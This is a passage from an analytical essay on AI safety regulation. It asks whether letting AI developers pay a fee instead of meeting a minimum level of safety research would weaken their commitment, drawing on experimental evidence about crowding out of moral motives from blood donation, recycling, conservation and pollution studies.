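A reward thus attracts people who want the money and puts off some who wanted the respect. If enough people care about respect, total effort can fall as the reward grows, then rise again once the reward is large enough to make up for the lost respect. Even a very small reward can sharply reduce effort when people differ much more in greed than in devotion to the activity and care at least slightly about looking greedy.

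Bénabou and Tirole cite a blood donation study by Mellström and Johannesson (2005) with 238 participants. A payment of about $7 cut the share of women willing to join a donor programme from 52% to 30%, but the share was 53% when they could pass the money on to a cancer charity. Men's willingness changed much less. This fits the model if women care more than men about seeming compassionate, but the results don't show that they do.

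The model applies less well to a company than to a person, because observers withdraw credit when they are unsure how much somebody wants money, and everybody already assumes that companies want it. If developers differed only a quarter as much in their interest in money as in their concern for safety, a reward of 1 would still leave them with about 94% of the credit. Individuals inside the company might have more to lose, such as a researcher who turned down better-paid work on capabilities. But the saved fee goes to her employer, so her colleagues have little reason to think that she does safety work for the money.

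Much also depends on whether people disapprove of the payment. *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* (Graf, Merz and colleagues, 2021) added social norms to the model and compared it with survey answers from 26,192 people in 28 European countries. In countries that gave blood donors time off work, people were more likely to have donated if the public found that incentive acceptable. Graf and colleagues found no statistically significant link of this kind for financial incentives, and their data can't show whether norms changed behaviour or behaviour changed norms. Still, in an industry where everyone regards buying credits as normal, a company that bought them might lose no respect.

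If an option to pay weakens commitment because people worry about what others think, the effect should be smaller when payments are secret. Suppose the regulator told nobody which developers had paid, and most of the developers' own staff didn't know either. If commitment still fell as much as it would under full publicity, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

### Payment and guilt

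People also judge themselves, and their memories may be incomplete. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people remember their actions more easily than their motives, so they partly infer what they are like from what they have done. Their equation still applies, with the person's later self as the observer.

Paying could weaken a developer's sense of duty through moral licensing, which means feeling free to do worse after doing, or paying for, something good. An executive who has approved $40 million for outside research can think he has done a great deal for safety, and may then find it easier to shorten a round of testing the following month. Unlike the worry about reputation, moral licensing doesn't require anyone else to know about the payment.

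Paying may also make it easier for developers to avoid asking what the skipped safety work would have found. In an experiment by Dana, Kuang and Weber (2003), which Bénabou and Tirole cite, people could choose not to learn how their decisions affected others. Many who would otherwise have been generous chose not to learn and then acted selfishly. A certificate that a developer has met its obligations by paying could give the developer a similar excuse.

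If paying weakens a duty by relieving guilt, a higher price may not help. A large payment could relieve more guilt than a small one, and a payment that funds safety research could relieve more than one that goes to the treasury. The form of payment that most improves safety elsewhere might therefore be the one that most weakens the company's own commitment.

Paying can also strengthen a commitment to safety. Someone who infers his character from his actions could see the same $40 million as evidence that he is the sort of person who supports safety, and behave accordingly. To tell which effect was stronger, a researcher would have to look at safety practices the payment doesn't cover, such as how promptly a developer reports incidents. If, after paying, developers were at least as careful about these practices as similar developers that did all the work themselves, licensing would be a poor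 explanation for any loss of commitment.

### Choice and control

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan offer an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt, reputation or hidden information. In an experiment by Deci that Bénabou and Tirole describe, college students worked on an interesting puzzle, some for pay and some for nothing. In a later period of free time, when no money was on offer, the students who had been paid spent much less time on the puzzle than the others and reported less interest in it.

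Deci and Ryan's explanation is that people need to feel that they are acting by choice and are good at what they do. A reward that feels controlling makes people feel less free and lowers their motivation, while one that mainly tells them they have done well makes them feel more competent and can raise it. Controlling rewards should lower motivation more for interesting work, because people have little intrinsic motivation to lose when a task is dull. A safety floor might therefore reduce motivation more among researchers working on an unsolved alignment problem than among staff filling in a routine checklist.

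This account may favour a payable floor over a strict one, because a payable floor puts pressure on a developer but still leaves it a choice. In an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2004), people behaved much less generously when the person they were dealing with had removed their most selfish options, which is more or less what a strict floor does. Bénabou and Tirole similarly argue that handing someone a decision can show confidence in them, and that people who feel trusted may try harder. However, fines can also seem controlling. Bénabou and Tirole mention labour experiments in which participants made less effort when their contract included fines for poor work.

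The company's leaders, not its researchers, would choose whether to pay, so a payable floor could leave executives feeling more autonomous and researchers less so. When an executive pays instead of funding a project, the researchers who wanted to do it have less freedom than they would under a strict floor, which at least guarantees that the company needs somebody's safety project.

If people lose commitment because they have less autonomy, those whose motivation falls should also feel controlled. Laboratory results are mixed. Boal and Cummings (1981), for example, found that intrinsic motivation changed but people's sense of acting for their own reasons did not. If researchers who had a say in the decision to pay lost as much commitment as those who had no say, that would also suggest a cause other than autonomy.

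### The economist's reply

An economist could accept all of this and still want developers to have the option to pay. A legislator needs safety work, and she can get it even from developers who care very little about safety if the price of not doing it is high enough. If a low price suggests that a shortfall is harmless, she can raise the price.

Bénabou and Tirole give a precise version of this reply. When incentives cost society nothing, a policymaker can get the behaviour she wants by setting them at the right level, and has no reason to adjust them for what people will infer from them. She should consider those inferences only when incentives are costly, as with prison or subsidies paid from scarce public money. A fee brings in money, so it is closer to the costless case than a subsidy is, although collecting it and checking each developer's figures would still cost something.

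The reply is weaker where a regulator can't see the behaviour she wants. Bénabou and Tirole consider two activities that depend on the same public spirit, one controlled by incentives and the other only by social approval. Strong incentives for the first can lead people to think public spirit is scarce, which weakens the norm that supports the second. A buy-out price covers only units of research, so raising it won't make an engineer more likely to speak up about a worrying test result.

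### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and a different developer from the earlier examples. One unit of money is the cost of having outside researchers do one unit of safety work.

Each extra unit of its own safety work costs this developer more than the last, because it takes people away from increasingly valuable projects. At s units, the marginal cost is 0.05s, so it is 0.6 at 12 units and 1 at 20. The developer's commitment makes each unit worth 0.6 to it, counting both its leaders' convictions and the respect they gain. With no law, it does 12 units, because beyond that the marginal cost exceeds 0.6.

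A legislator then sets a floor of 20 units and a buy-out price of 0.3. Each unit of safety work now saves the developer 0.3, so it stops where 0.05s equals its commitment plus 0.3. If commitment stays at 0.6, the developer does 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18 units. The table also shows what happens if commitment falls, assuming the government spends the whole fee on outside research.

| Commitment per unit after the law | Units inside the developer | Units the fee buys outside | Total | Units inside after repeal |
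|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 18 | 0.6 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 4 |

In the middle row, the developer has lost a third of its commitment but still does two more units of safety work than before the law. In the last row, it has lost two thirds and does two fewer units than before the law.

By the same condition, **internal safety work falls only if the lost commitment is worth more than the price.** If m is the original commitment, L the amount lost and p the price, the developer does m ÷ 0.05 units before the law and (m − L + p) ÷ 0.05 afterwards, as long as the second figure is no more than 20. The change is (p − L) ÷ 0.05, which is negative only if L is greater than p. Here the loss has to exceed 0.3, or half of the original commitment. How steeply costs rise affects the size of the fall but not whether there is one.

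Low prices are the riskiest under this rule if most of the loss of commitment comes from having a price at all. Suppose that any price reduces commitment from 0.6 to 0.4. At a price of 0.1, the developer does 10 units of safety work, fewer than with no law. At 0.3 it does 14, and at 0.6 it does the full 20.

A legislator who relies on how the developer behaved before the law could also set the wrong price. For the developer to do 20 units, commitment and price must add up to 1. If commitment is 0.6, a price of 0.4 is enough. But if commitment then falls to 0.2, the developer does only 12 units at that price, the same as with no law. The economist's remedy still works, but the price has to be 0.8, twice as high. At a price of 1, the developer would do all 20 units even if it had no commitment left.

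If the law is then repealed and commitment stays at 0.2, the developer does 4 units, a third of what it did before the law.

Total safety work can rise even when the developer's own work falls. In the last row of the table, the developer's own work falls from 12 units before the law to 10. The developer pays 0.3 for each of its 10 missing units, and these payments, which add up to 3, buy 3 units of outside work. That brings the total to 13. The total would drop below 12 only if commitment fell below about 0.13. These figures count an outside unit as equal to an internal one. With commitment at 0.2, the total exceeds the original 12 only if an outside unit is worth more than two thirds of an internal one.

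## How often do payments and prices weaken moral motives?

Prices and payments seldom seem to reduce individuals' motivation by more than they add to it. In most field trials, people did more of something when offered a reward, and researchers who kept measuring after the reward ended have rarely found people doing less than before it began. The exceptions matter because several involve people who were already doing a lot without pay, and a safety floor would apply to companies that already have safety teams.

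### Titmuss and his critics

The modern debate began with Richard Titmuss, a British social scientist whose book *The Gift Relationship* (1970) compared paid blood donation in the United States with unpaid donation in Britain. According to IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review of the evidence since then, Titmuss argued that payment would lower the quality of donated blood by attracting poorer donors, who were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis, and would reduce the supply by driving away people who gave for altruistic reasons.

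Economists, including Kenneth Arrow, doubted that paying for blood would reduce voluntary giving, since people could still give it for nothing. Arrow also doubted that payment explained why the American system wasted more blood, because he could not see how the two were linked. Singer replied in *Altruism and Commerce* that Titmuss had given a link: blood goes off, so an efficient service needs a regular supply.

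Paying for blood still leaves people free to give it without payment, and a payment option likewise leaves every AI developer free to do all 20 units of required safety work itself. The option can therefore weaken commitment only by changing what the work means to people or what others think of them for doing it.

Early tests did little to settle the question. In 1973, Upton found that offering money made people who had never given blood more likely to give, but made previous donors less likely to. However, the economist Macis points out that Upton mentioned the money while recruiting participants, which may have affected who signed up.

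### The Gothenburg experiment

The best-known modern test is the Swedish experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson asked students at Gothenburg University to take the health examination that Swedes must pass before they can give blood. After a short talk by a nurse, the students were randomly assigned to one of three rooms, each with a different offer.

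Bénabou and Tirole relied on an early version of the results. The final version covers 262 students, and its results are less clear for the whole group than for the women.

| Offer | All students who agreed | Women who agreed | Men who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 43% | 52% | about a third |
| 50 kronor | 33% | 30% | about a third |
| 50 kronor, to keep or give to charity | 44% | 53% | about a third |

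The ten-point fall among all students was not statistically significant. The fall among women was significant, but Mellström and Johannesson hadn't predicted a difference between the sexes and had too few participants to study one reliably. When they controlled for each woman's faculty, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). The experiment is decent evidence that offering $7 did not increase the number of donors, and weaker evidence that it reduced the number.

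The experimenters also left out 98 students who had given blood in the previous five years, because they wanted to study new donors. But a developer that already does safety research is more like those 98 students than like the 262 who remained.

### Rewards at real blood drives

Larger studies of real donors mostly found that rewards increase blood donations. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed these studies in *Science* in May 2013 and argued that health authorities should reconsider their opposition to rewards, according to IZA's *Economic incentives increase blood donations without negative consequences*. The review covered 19 rewards in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina, ranging from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work. Eighteen increased donations, and Macis says more valuable rewards had larger effects wherever researchers could compare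 them. The exception was a free cholesterol test, although people in earlier surveys had named free health checks among the rewards they would most like.

The evidence also didn't support Titmuss's worry about quality. Researchers found no effect on blood safety from the 15 rewards for which they had data, according to Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?*.

The count of 18 out of 19 doesn't measure how much extra blood the rewards produced. The same three economists studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, and according to an abstract in Blattman's *Markets in bloody everything*, a substantial proportion of the extra donors had left neighbouring drives that offered nothing. A regulator could overestimate the effect of a safety floor in the same way. If a developer avoids the fee by hiring safety researchers from a university, its count goes up while the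 world has about as much safety research as before.

Macis offers several explanations for why the field results differ from the older ones. Donors at real blood drives didn't know they were being studied, so they may have worried less about their image. Few received cash, and a T-shirt can feel like thanks. They also usually got the reward just for turning up, so they had no reason to lie about their health.

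These explanations make the trials less reassuring for a safety floor. Nobody would see a charge for eight missing units of safety work as a thank-you. The regulator, the press and the company's own staff would be watching, and the company would gain by relabelling other work as safety research.

Some of the field evidence is less favorable than the headline result. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, a study in Argentina by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, found that only the more valuable rewards brought in more blood donors. *Rewarding Altruism?*, by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, found that people who had received a surprise reward were later less likely to give blood than people who had received none. Under a credit scheme, the developer most likely to get a surprise reward is the one that had been doing 28 units of safety work out of conviction. It would receive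 8 credits, worth $40 million at $5 million each, for work it was going to do anyway.

The dispute about blood donation isn't quite over either. VoxEU's *Blood money doesn't pay* argues that data from across Europe support the Gothenburg result. But the field trials are the better guide to whether modest rewards usually reduce donation, because they observed what actual donors did.

### Money for accepting nuclear waste

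The most famous evidence for crowding out concerns civic duty. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked Swiss villagers whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community. According to Mellström and Johannesson, people were less willing to accept it when offered compensation, and the amount made no significant difference.

If developers behaved like this, raising the buy-out price would not repair the damage. But in Gneezy and Rustichini's test experiment, only the tiny payment seemed to backfire.

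The villagers' answers have at least two other possible explanations. The offer of compensation might have made the repository sound more dangerous, in which case their sense of duty may not have changed. Or they might not have wanted to look as if they could be bought. IZA World of Labor notes that people in studies like this one stated their preferences face to face, and nobody in the interviews received any money or waste.

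The direction of payment also differs. The villagers would have been paid to bear a risk themselves, whereas a developer would pay while the public bore the risk. The study is therefore better evidence of how residents might react to compensation for a data centre next door than of how an executive would react to a buy-out price.

### Does any mention of money change how people think?

The amount might have made no difference because any mention of money turns a task into a market exchange, which is the explanation Gneezy and Rustichini gave for their test results. The usual evidence for this is "Effort for Payment" (2004), by Heyman and the behavioural economist Dan Ariely. In three experiments, with 614, 159 and 90 participants, they offered people cash, sweets, or sweets with the price attached. They reported that people responded to more cash but not to more sweets, and that stating the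 price made people treat sweets like cash.

The journal no longer has full confidence in these results. *Expression of Concern* (Bauer and Ariely, 2021) reports that a program that checks published statistics found 13 mismatches in the article. In six of them, a result reported as statistically significant was not significant when recalculated. Ariely could not find the original data, so nobody can say which figures are right.

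The article may have mislabeled t statistics as F statistics by mistake. The same number gives a different p-value depending on which statistic it is, and most of the published p-values are about right if the numbers are t statistics. Francis (2023), who reconstructed the data from the published graphs, also concluded that the original p-values might be valid.

In *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help*, Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the first of the three experiments in two studies with a total of 3,302 participants. People were indeed more sensitive to the value of a reward when it was cash, but more valuable rewards also worked better when they were goods. The supposed switch to market thinking therefore looks more like a difference of degree. FORRT's *Effort for Payment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

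This weakens one argument against a payment option, which is that putting any price on safety work would make a company treat it as a business matter instead of a moral one. It also gives less reason to think a developer could avoid the problem by paying in kind, for example by lending computing power to a university instead of giving money.

### A fee compared with a rule

All the studies so far compare a payment with no payment, and few experiments on individuals compare a price with an order. *Environmental Policies Can Buttress Conservation Norms* (Nolan, 2016) compares a price, an order and a condition with neither, first in a laboratory game and then in three towns.

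In the game, 92 students each believed they were in a group of eight. Each had 10 points per round and could put any number into a shared pot. The experimenter would double the pot and divide it equally, so a student got back a quarter of each point they gave. The experimenter recommended giving at least seven. In the second round, some students had to pay a fee of one point if they kept more than three. Others read that giving seven was compulsory, and that they would lose one point if the experimenter caught them giving less. The rest saw only the recommendation.

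Students gave 7.8 points on average under the fee, 7.8 under the rule and 6.5 with neither. Money explains only part of the increase under the fee. A student who would otherwise have given six points gained slightly by giving a seventh, because they lost three quarters of a point but avoided the one-point fee. A student who would have given five or fewer was better off paying the fee.

The fee strengthened students' moral motives, an effect called crowding in, about as much as the rule did. Both made students disapprove more of people who gave little. Among students facing the fee, 48% saw their choice as an ethical one, compared with 55% of those facing the rule and 28% of those with neither. On a seven-point scale, students' agreement that they would feel guilty about giving little averaged 4.5 under the fee, 4.0 under the rule and 3.5 with neither, although the differences across all the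 groups together were statistically weak (p = 0.12). In the third round, with neither the fee nor the rule in place, the groups again gave about the same.

Nolan then had researchers telephone residents of three Massachusetts towns, and 150 completed a survey. Recycling was voluntary in one town and compulsory in another. In the third, households paid for rubbish by weight or volume but could recycle for free. This scheme is close to a buy-out price, because every bottle a household throws away instead of recycling adds to its bill.

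On a five-point scale of guilt and shame about not recycling, the town with the rule averaged 4.3, the town with the price 3.8 and the town where recycling was voluntary 3.7. Feelings of obligation were therefore noticeably stronger in the town with the rule than in the voluntary town, but only slightly stronger in the town with the price. Nolan concludes that there were few meaningful differences between prices and rules, which is fair for the game but less so for the towns. The comparison between towns is limited, however, because the town with the rule was richer and better educated than the others, and only about 11% of the residents whom the researchers tried to reach took part.

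In the town that charged for rubbish, 22 people thought their neighbours recycled to save money, compared with 10 in the other two towns combined. But people in all three towns gave much the same reasons for their own recycling. The charge seems to have made people more cynical about their neighbours' motives without changing their own. If safety researchers reacted the same way, each might care as much as before but expect less support from colleagues when raising a concern.

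Other research that Nolan describes suggests that laws can strengthen norms. After Norway banned smoking in public places such as restaurants, people reported objecting more to guests who smoked in their homes, where the ban didn't apply. They were recalling their own past behaviour, perhaps inaccurately, but this is the kind of spillover that an advocate of a strict floor would hope for. Some evidence suggests that prices can strengthen norms too. Thøgersen (2003) found that residents who paid for their rubbish felt a stronger personal duty to recycle.

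Nolan explains the mixed results by arguing that a fine or fee strengthens whatever view people already take of an activity. Most people see recycling as a moral matter and paying for daycare as a commercial arrangement, so a charge reinforces each view. She also cites a study by Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca (2014), in which people broke a rule more often, and thought it less wrong to do so, when the fine was compensation rather than punishment. That finding is relevant here because a buy-out price is compensation almost by definition.

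### What happens when the payments stop?

While a payment lasts, researchers see only the combined effect of the money and whatever motive remains. Once the money stops, they can observe the motive more directly. Conservation schemes offer many such cases, because governments and charities often pay landowners to protect forests or water for a few years and then run out of funds.

Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other users of natural resources made 44,540 conservation decisions. Payments increased conservation while they lasted, and people did not conserve less once they ended. Monash University's *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?* puts the number of experiments at 16 and reports that payments had the most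 effect on people who had been conserving little. Vorlaufer and colleagues question how well such experiments measure crowding out and how far the results apply elsewhere. Many of the experiments were short, and participants know that an experiment will soon end.

Individual studies have found similar results. In *Temporary PES do not crowd out and may crowd in*, Moros, Velez and colleagues (2023) offered Colombian farmers payments that depended on either their own conservation or a group's. After the payments ended, conservation did not fall below its unpaid level and may have risen. Steimanis, in *Motivations*, reports another Colombian study, of people dropped from a real payment programme, which found no loss of motivation or donations. In the longest follow-up, *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (2023) found no harm six years after a scheme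 in Uganda ended.

The pattern also appears outside conservation. In Indian village schools that monitored teachers and paid them for attendance, teacher absence fell and stayed lower after the programme ended, according to IZA World of Labor. Blood donors also gave at least as much after a reward ended as before it began, except those who had received the reward unexpectedly.

This is evidence that repealing a safety floor would not leave a developer doing less than it did before the law. But almost all of it concerns rewards for doing something good, while a buy-out price is a charge for falling short, so it gives weaker support for expecting commitment to recover after repeal. The little evidence on charges comes mainly from Nolan's third round, where giving returned to normal, and the daycare studies, where lateness stayed high.

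### Giving beyond what the payment covers

Researchers can also separate a payment's effect on motives from its effect as an incentive by paying for an activity only up to a point and watching what people do beyond it. For example, if a blood bank rewards only one donation a year, a donor gets nothing for the second. If the reward makes the second donation less likely, it has changed how the donor feels about giving.

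Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, studied this question with 2,058 people in rural Senegal. Each person played two donation games with real money, in random order. In one game, donors received a private benefit that grew with their donation up to a threshold, and in the other they received none. People who gave more than the threshold in the game without a benefit gave 13% less, on average, in the game with one.

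Economists usually assume that a reward changes what people gain or lose from an action but not their values. In a review, Bowles and Polania-Reyes (2012) use the term "non-separability" for cases where this assumption fails and people's generosity depends on the reward they face. If the assumption holds, a benefit that stops at the threshold should not affect the part of a donation above it. A fall in that part is therefore better evidence of weaker motivation than a fall in blood donation, where the effects of money and motive are hard to separate.

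Some of the 13% may be a statistical accident. The people who give the most in one game will tend to give less in another, because some of them were unusually generous that time. Lancker and colleagues reply that this would happen whichever game came first, whereas the fall was much larger when the game with the benefit came second. This helps their case but doesn't settle it, because people becoming less generous by the second game, for any reason, could produce much the same pattern.

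If the result holds, the fall was larger among people who had given more and among wealthier and better-educated people. There was no strong fall when the game with the benefit came first, so the benefit did little harm after it was removed. Lancker and colleagues conclude that payments are riskiest where people already give voluntarily, especially if many of them give more than the payment would cover.

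### Averages from larger collections of studies

Psychologists and economists have also pooled hundreds of results from schools, workplaces and laboratories. These collections are mostly about performance rather than moral duty, so they are relevant to safety research mainly because it is skilled and often enjoyable work.

*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli and colleagues, 2014) combined 183 samples covering 212,468 people. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not there were incentives. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Intrinsic motivation mattered less when incentives depended directly on performance than when the link was indirect. It was the better predictor of the quality of people's work, while incentives were the better predictor of the quantity.

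The last finding is the most useful for a legislator, because a safety floor counts units of research and a buy-out price depends directly on that count. A floor with a buy-out price might therefore get companies to do more safety research while doing little for its quality, even if nobody's motivation fell. Cerasoli and colleagues found that motivation explained less of the difference in performance between people when pay depended on results, but they did not show that incentives had weakened anyone's motivation.

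In the working paper *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals. The average correlation between financial incentives and performance was 0.046, which is negligible by the standard they use. It fell to about 0.02 after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour some results over others. One of their methods implied that positive, statistically significant results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Only laboratory experiments showed a clearly positive effect, and even there the correlation was about 0.07.

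An average near zero could mean that people mostly ignored the money, or that it motivated some and discouraged others about equally. The collection doesn't show which, because it records people's performance but not their motives. The result is awkward both for enthusiasts for pricing, who would expect a clear positive effect, and for people who think money generally backfires, who would expect a negative one.

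Correcting for publication bias may matter in the other direction too. In economics, where most people expect pay to work, the unpublished results are probably those where it didn't. In psychology, a surprising failure of rewards may be easier to publish than a success, and Cala and colleagues note that none of the earlier collections in psychology corrected for publication bias. Those collections disagree with each other, but the most cited ones found that rewards reduced intrinsic motivation and, for interesting tasks, performance.

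### Where would a safety floor fall?

Crowding out is more likely when a payment looks like the price of a service than when it looks like thanks. A payment option would look like a price, because it is meant to let a company buy its way out of a requirement. Paying into an outside fund might weaken that impression slightly, since a company could see its payment as a contribution to safety research.

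IZA World of Labor identifies unfamiliarity as another condition. Rewards had positive effects mostly where donors were used to them, while many of the studies that found harm put people in situations that were new to them. A safety floor would be unfamiliar to everyone in its first years, but less so to executives, who already pay for permits and licences, than to researchers, who may never have seen a price on their work. If unfamiliarity causes the harm, some of the early damage might fade.

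Small payments are riskier than large ones in some of the experiments, but not in the nuclear waste case. Whether a buy-out price is small depends on the company. A $40 million fee would be 8% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

The effect also depends on whether people already see the activity as moral or commercial, and a developer could see safety work either way. Many safety researchers took their jobs because they worry about the technology, and on Nolan's account a charge might strengthen their moral view of the work. Executives who divide computing power between teams probably see a budget decision, and experiments in which people play managers suggest that a penalty can make such decisions feel more like business. Evidence about individuals can't show whose view would prevail inside a company.

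In these studies, moral motives weakened mostly among people who were already generous. In Upton's study, previous donors became less willing to donate when offered money, and in Senegal the largest donors cut back the most. Payments for conservation, by contrast, worked best on people who had been doing little. A minimum safety requirement that developers could meet by paying might therefore improve the worst developers but weaken the commitment of the best.

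Suppose one developer did 10 units of safety work before the law and another did 28, and the law sets a minimum of 20 units and charges a fee for each missing unit. The fee persuades the first developer to do 12. The second owes no fee, but if it reacted like the larger donors in Senegal, it would do 13% less, or about 24 units. Together they would do about 36 units instead of 38, not counting any research funded by the first developer's fee. The 13% figure comes from a donation game and is not a reliable estimate for research budgets. But the second developer would still be above the minimum, so a regulator who checked only for shortfalls would not notice the drop.

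## Do companies treat obligations they can pay off as prices?

Because a company can't feel guilty, it may seem that a payment option couldn't weaken an AI developer's commitment to safety. On this view, money may change the motives of parents and blood donors, but a developer only ever does safety work that is profitable, so it has no commitment to weaken.

But people make a company's decisions, and the person who chooses how many chips the safety team gets can feel guilty. Weber, Kopelman and Messick suggest in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas* that people choosing between their own interest and the common good ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A research director's answer could depend on whether the situation looks like a question of safety or of cost, and a price might make it look like one of cost.

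This reply applies to some companies more than others. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, a study of diesel emissions from small trucking firms, found that managers' economic choices explained how much their trucks polluted. These firms faced minimal public pressure, unlike the large companies in earlier studies. A frontier developer is large and closely watched, but it also faces fierce competition. If competition leaves its managers as little freedom to act on conscience as the trucking managers had, they have little commitment to safety for a payment option to weaken.

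### The pollution experiments

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) ran the best-known test of how penalties affect managers' thinking. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002), a review Messick co-wrote, describes the task and the results. Participants imagined that their company had agreed to reduce its emissions and decided whether to keep to the agreement. Over three studies, Tenbrunsel and Messick compared no sanctions, strong sanctions and weak ones, which meant a small fine and a remote chance of getting caught.

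People cheated more under weak sanctions than under none. Sanctions also led more of them to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one, which psychologists call a change of decision frame. Strong sanctions reduced cheating only among people who saw the choice as a business decision. Those who saw it as an ethical one rarely cheated, whatever the penalty.

A penalty affects behaviour in two ways. It changes how many people treat cheating as a business decision rather than an ethical one, and it changes the costs that those people weigh. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers who see an ethical choice never cheat. Without a fine, 60 out of 100 managers see an ethical choice and half of the other 40 cheat, so 20 cheat in total. With a small fine, only 30 see an ethical choice and 40% of the other 70 cheat, so 28 cheat in total. More managers cheat even though the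 fine has made cheating less profitable.

**A fine backfires if it increases the number of business-minded managers by a larger factor than it reduces their rate of cheating.** Here the number grows by a factor of 1.75, from 40 to 70, while the rate shrinks by a factor of only 1.25, from 50% to 40%. A fine large enough to cut the rate to 10% would leave 7 cheats. If the government then repealed that fine and all 70 managers still saw the choice as a business decision, 35 of them would cheat, half the total, compared with 20 before the fine.

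The experiments are about managers and pollution, so they come closer to a safety floor than a daycare does. But the decisions were hypothetical, and nobody had to explain a missed target to a board. The sanctions also punished people for breaking an agreement, whereas a buy-out price would make the shortfall legal, which could make developers even more likely to see it as a business decision. However, the sanctions were weak partly because a cheat would probably escape them. A developer that reported its shortfall honestly would be certain to pay, so a buy-out price would be weak only if it was low.

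### Thinking like a business

Brief exposure to business language can lead people to think in business terms. In an experiment by Elliot and colleagues (1998), described by Kopelman and colleagues, participants read news briefs about either entrepreneurial or cooperative business strategies, then played a supposedly unrelated game in which they could contribute to a common good. Those who had read about entrepreneurs cooperated in 39% of rounds, compared with 75% for those who had read about cooperation. An annual budget line labeled "safety buy-out" might have a similar effect to the entrepreneurial news briefs, though the effect of the briefs may wear off within an hour.

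In *It's Just Business*, Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022) found that putting people in a business frame made them more willing to misrepresent the facts than putting them in an ethical frame. People in a business frame also did more cost-benefit analysis, showed less concern for others, and thought about the decision in more concrete terms and less in terms of broad principle. In their final studies, the researchers altered these ways of thinking directly and could make misrepresentation either more or less common.

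According to the notes to *It's Just Business*, the researchers expected people in a business frame to focus more on themselves, but their early studies did not support this. Business-minded managers may therefore be no greedier than anyone else. They may just think less about the people a decision could hurt, who in AI safety are mostly strangers.

The finding about misrepresentation matters for any safety floor because developers would have to report how much safety work they do. A manager who sees the floor as a business matter may be more willing to count an ordinary engineer as a safety researcher. But Rees and colleagues assigned the frames themselves, so their study doesn't show that putting a price on an obligation makes people see it as a business matter.

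### Fines without blame

The Securities and Exchange Commission, America's financial regulator, settles most of its cases without requiring the accused to admit anything. Critics say this turns a penalty into a cost of doing business. *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016) tested this criticism on 480 people recruited online, about two thirds of whom had supervised others at work.

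Sooy used two cases. In one, taken from Tenbrunsel and Messick, the participant ran a plant that gave off a toxic gas and chose how much of the time to run expensive equipment that removed it. The law required running it at least 80% of the time. In the other, the participant was an underwriter with bad news about a company that was about to sell shares, and could disclose it clearly, bury it in legal language or keep quiet. Sooy varied whether the expected fine was larger or smaller than the gain from breaking the rule, whether the manager or the firm would pay it, and whether a settlement included an admission of fault.

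| Condition | Saw an ethical choice | Met the legal minimum | Did more than the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak fine | 44% | 92% | 40% |
| Strong fine | 36% | 96% | 40% |
| No admission of fault | 35% | 92% | 36% |
| Admission of fault | 44% | 96% | 43% |

A stronger fine made more people comply, but fewer people saw the decision as an ethical one, and the number who went beyond the minimum did not rise. The drop in ethical thinking is only suggestive, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. Requiring an admission of fault increased compliance about as much as the stronger fine did, and it also increased ethical thinking.

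Of the participants who saw the choice as ethical, 65% did more than the minimum, compared with 18% of those who saw it as a business or legal choice. But participants described the choice only after they had made it. Someone who had just chosen the cleanest option had a good reason to call the decision ethical, so the link may arise partly because people's choices affected how they described them.

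Sooy did not test a condition without sanctions, so the dissertation can't confirm that a weak fine is worse than none. Its results give some reason to doubt that claim, since more than nine in ten people complied under the weak fine even though breaking the rule would have been profitable. But they gave up nothing real by complying, and a manager with an actual bonus at stake might have been less likely to comply.

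A buy-out price is designed to be charged without blame, and the firm, not a manager, would pay it. Sooy found that when the firm was liable, an admission of fault made no further difference to ethical thinking. When managers themselves were liable, 47% saw the choice as an ethical one if they would have to admit fault, compared with 29% if they wouldn't. An executive who approves a buy-out from company funds, without anyone being named, would be in a very different position from the managers whose thinking was affected by blame.

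In the plant case, 152 of the 251 participants ran the equipment exactly 80% of the time, and only 49 ran it all the time. A legal minimum seems to become a target for many people even when they can't pay to go below it. A strict safety floor would risk becoming a target for developers that now do more than it requires.

### Buying out a rival

An experiment by Blount White (1994), also covered in the review by Kopelman and colleagues, included something closer to a payment option. Each participant played a corporation that drew on a limited supply of water. When the water was running low, half of the groups could pay members to leave. Blount White expected paying to make the remaining members more aware of the consequences of overuse, and so more careful.

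The water did not last longer in the groups that could pay, and in later rounds their members used more of it than members of the other groups did. Blount White suggested that people who had paid felt they had bought the right to consume more. By analogy, a developer that bought credits from a rival might feel entitled to do even less safety work than it had planned.

Many participants later gave another explanation, saying they had taken as much water as possible and then tried to get someone to buy them out. That is a sensible response to a badly designed market, and it doesn't require a change in anyone's morals. The buyout option also removed a user without capping what the others took. By contrast, credits under a safety floor would come with a fixed requirement, so a developer that did less safety work would have to buy more credits.

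### America's fuel-economy fines

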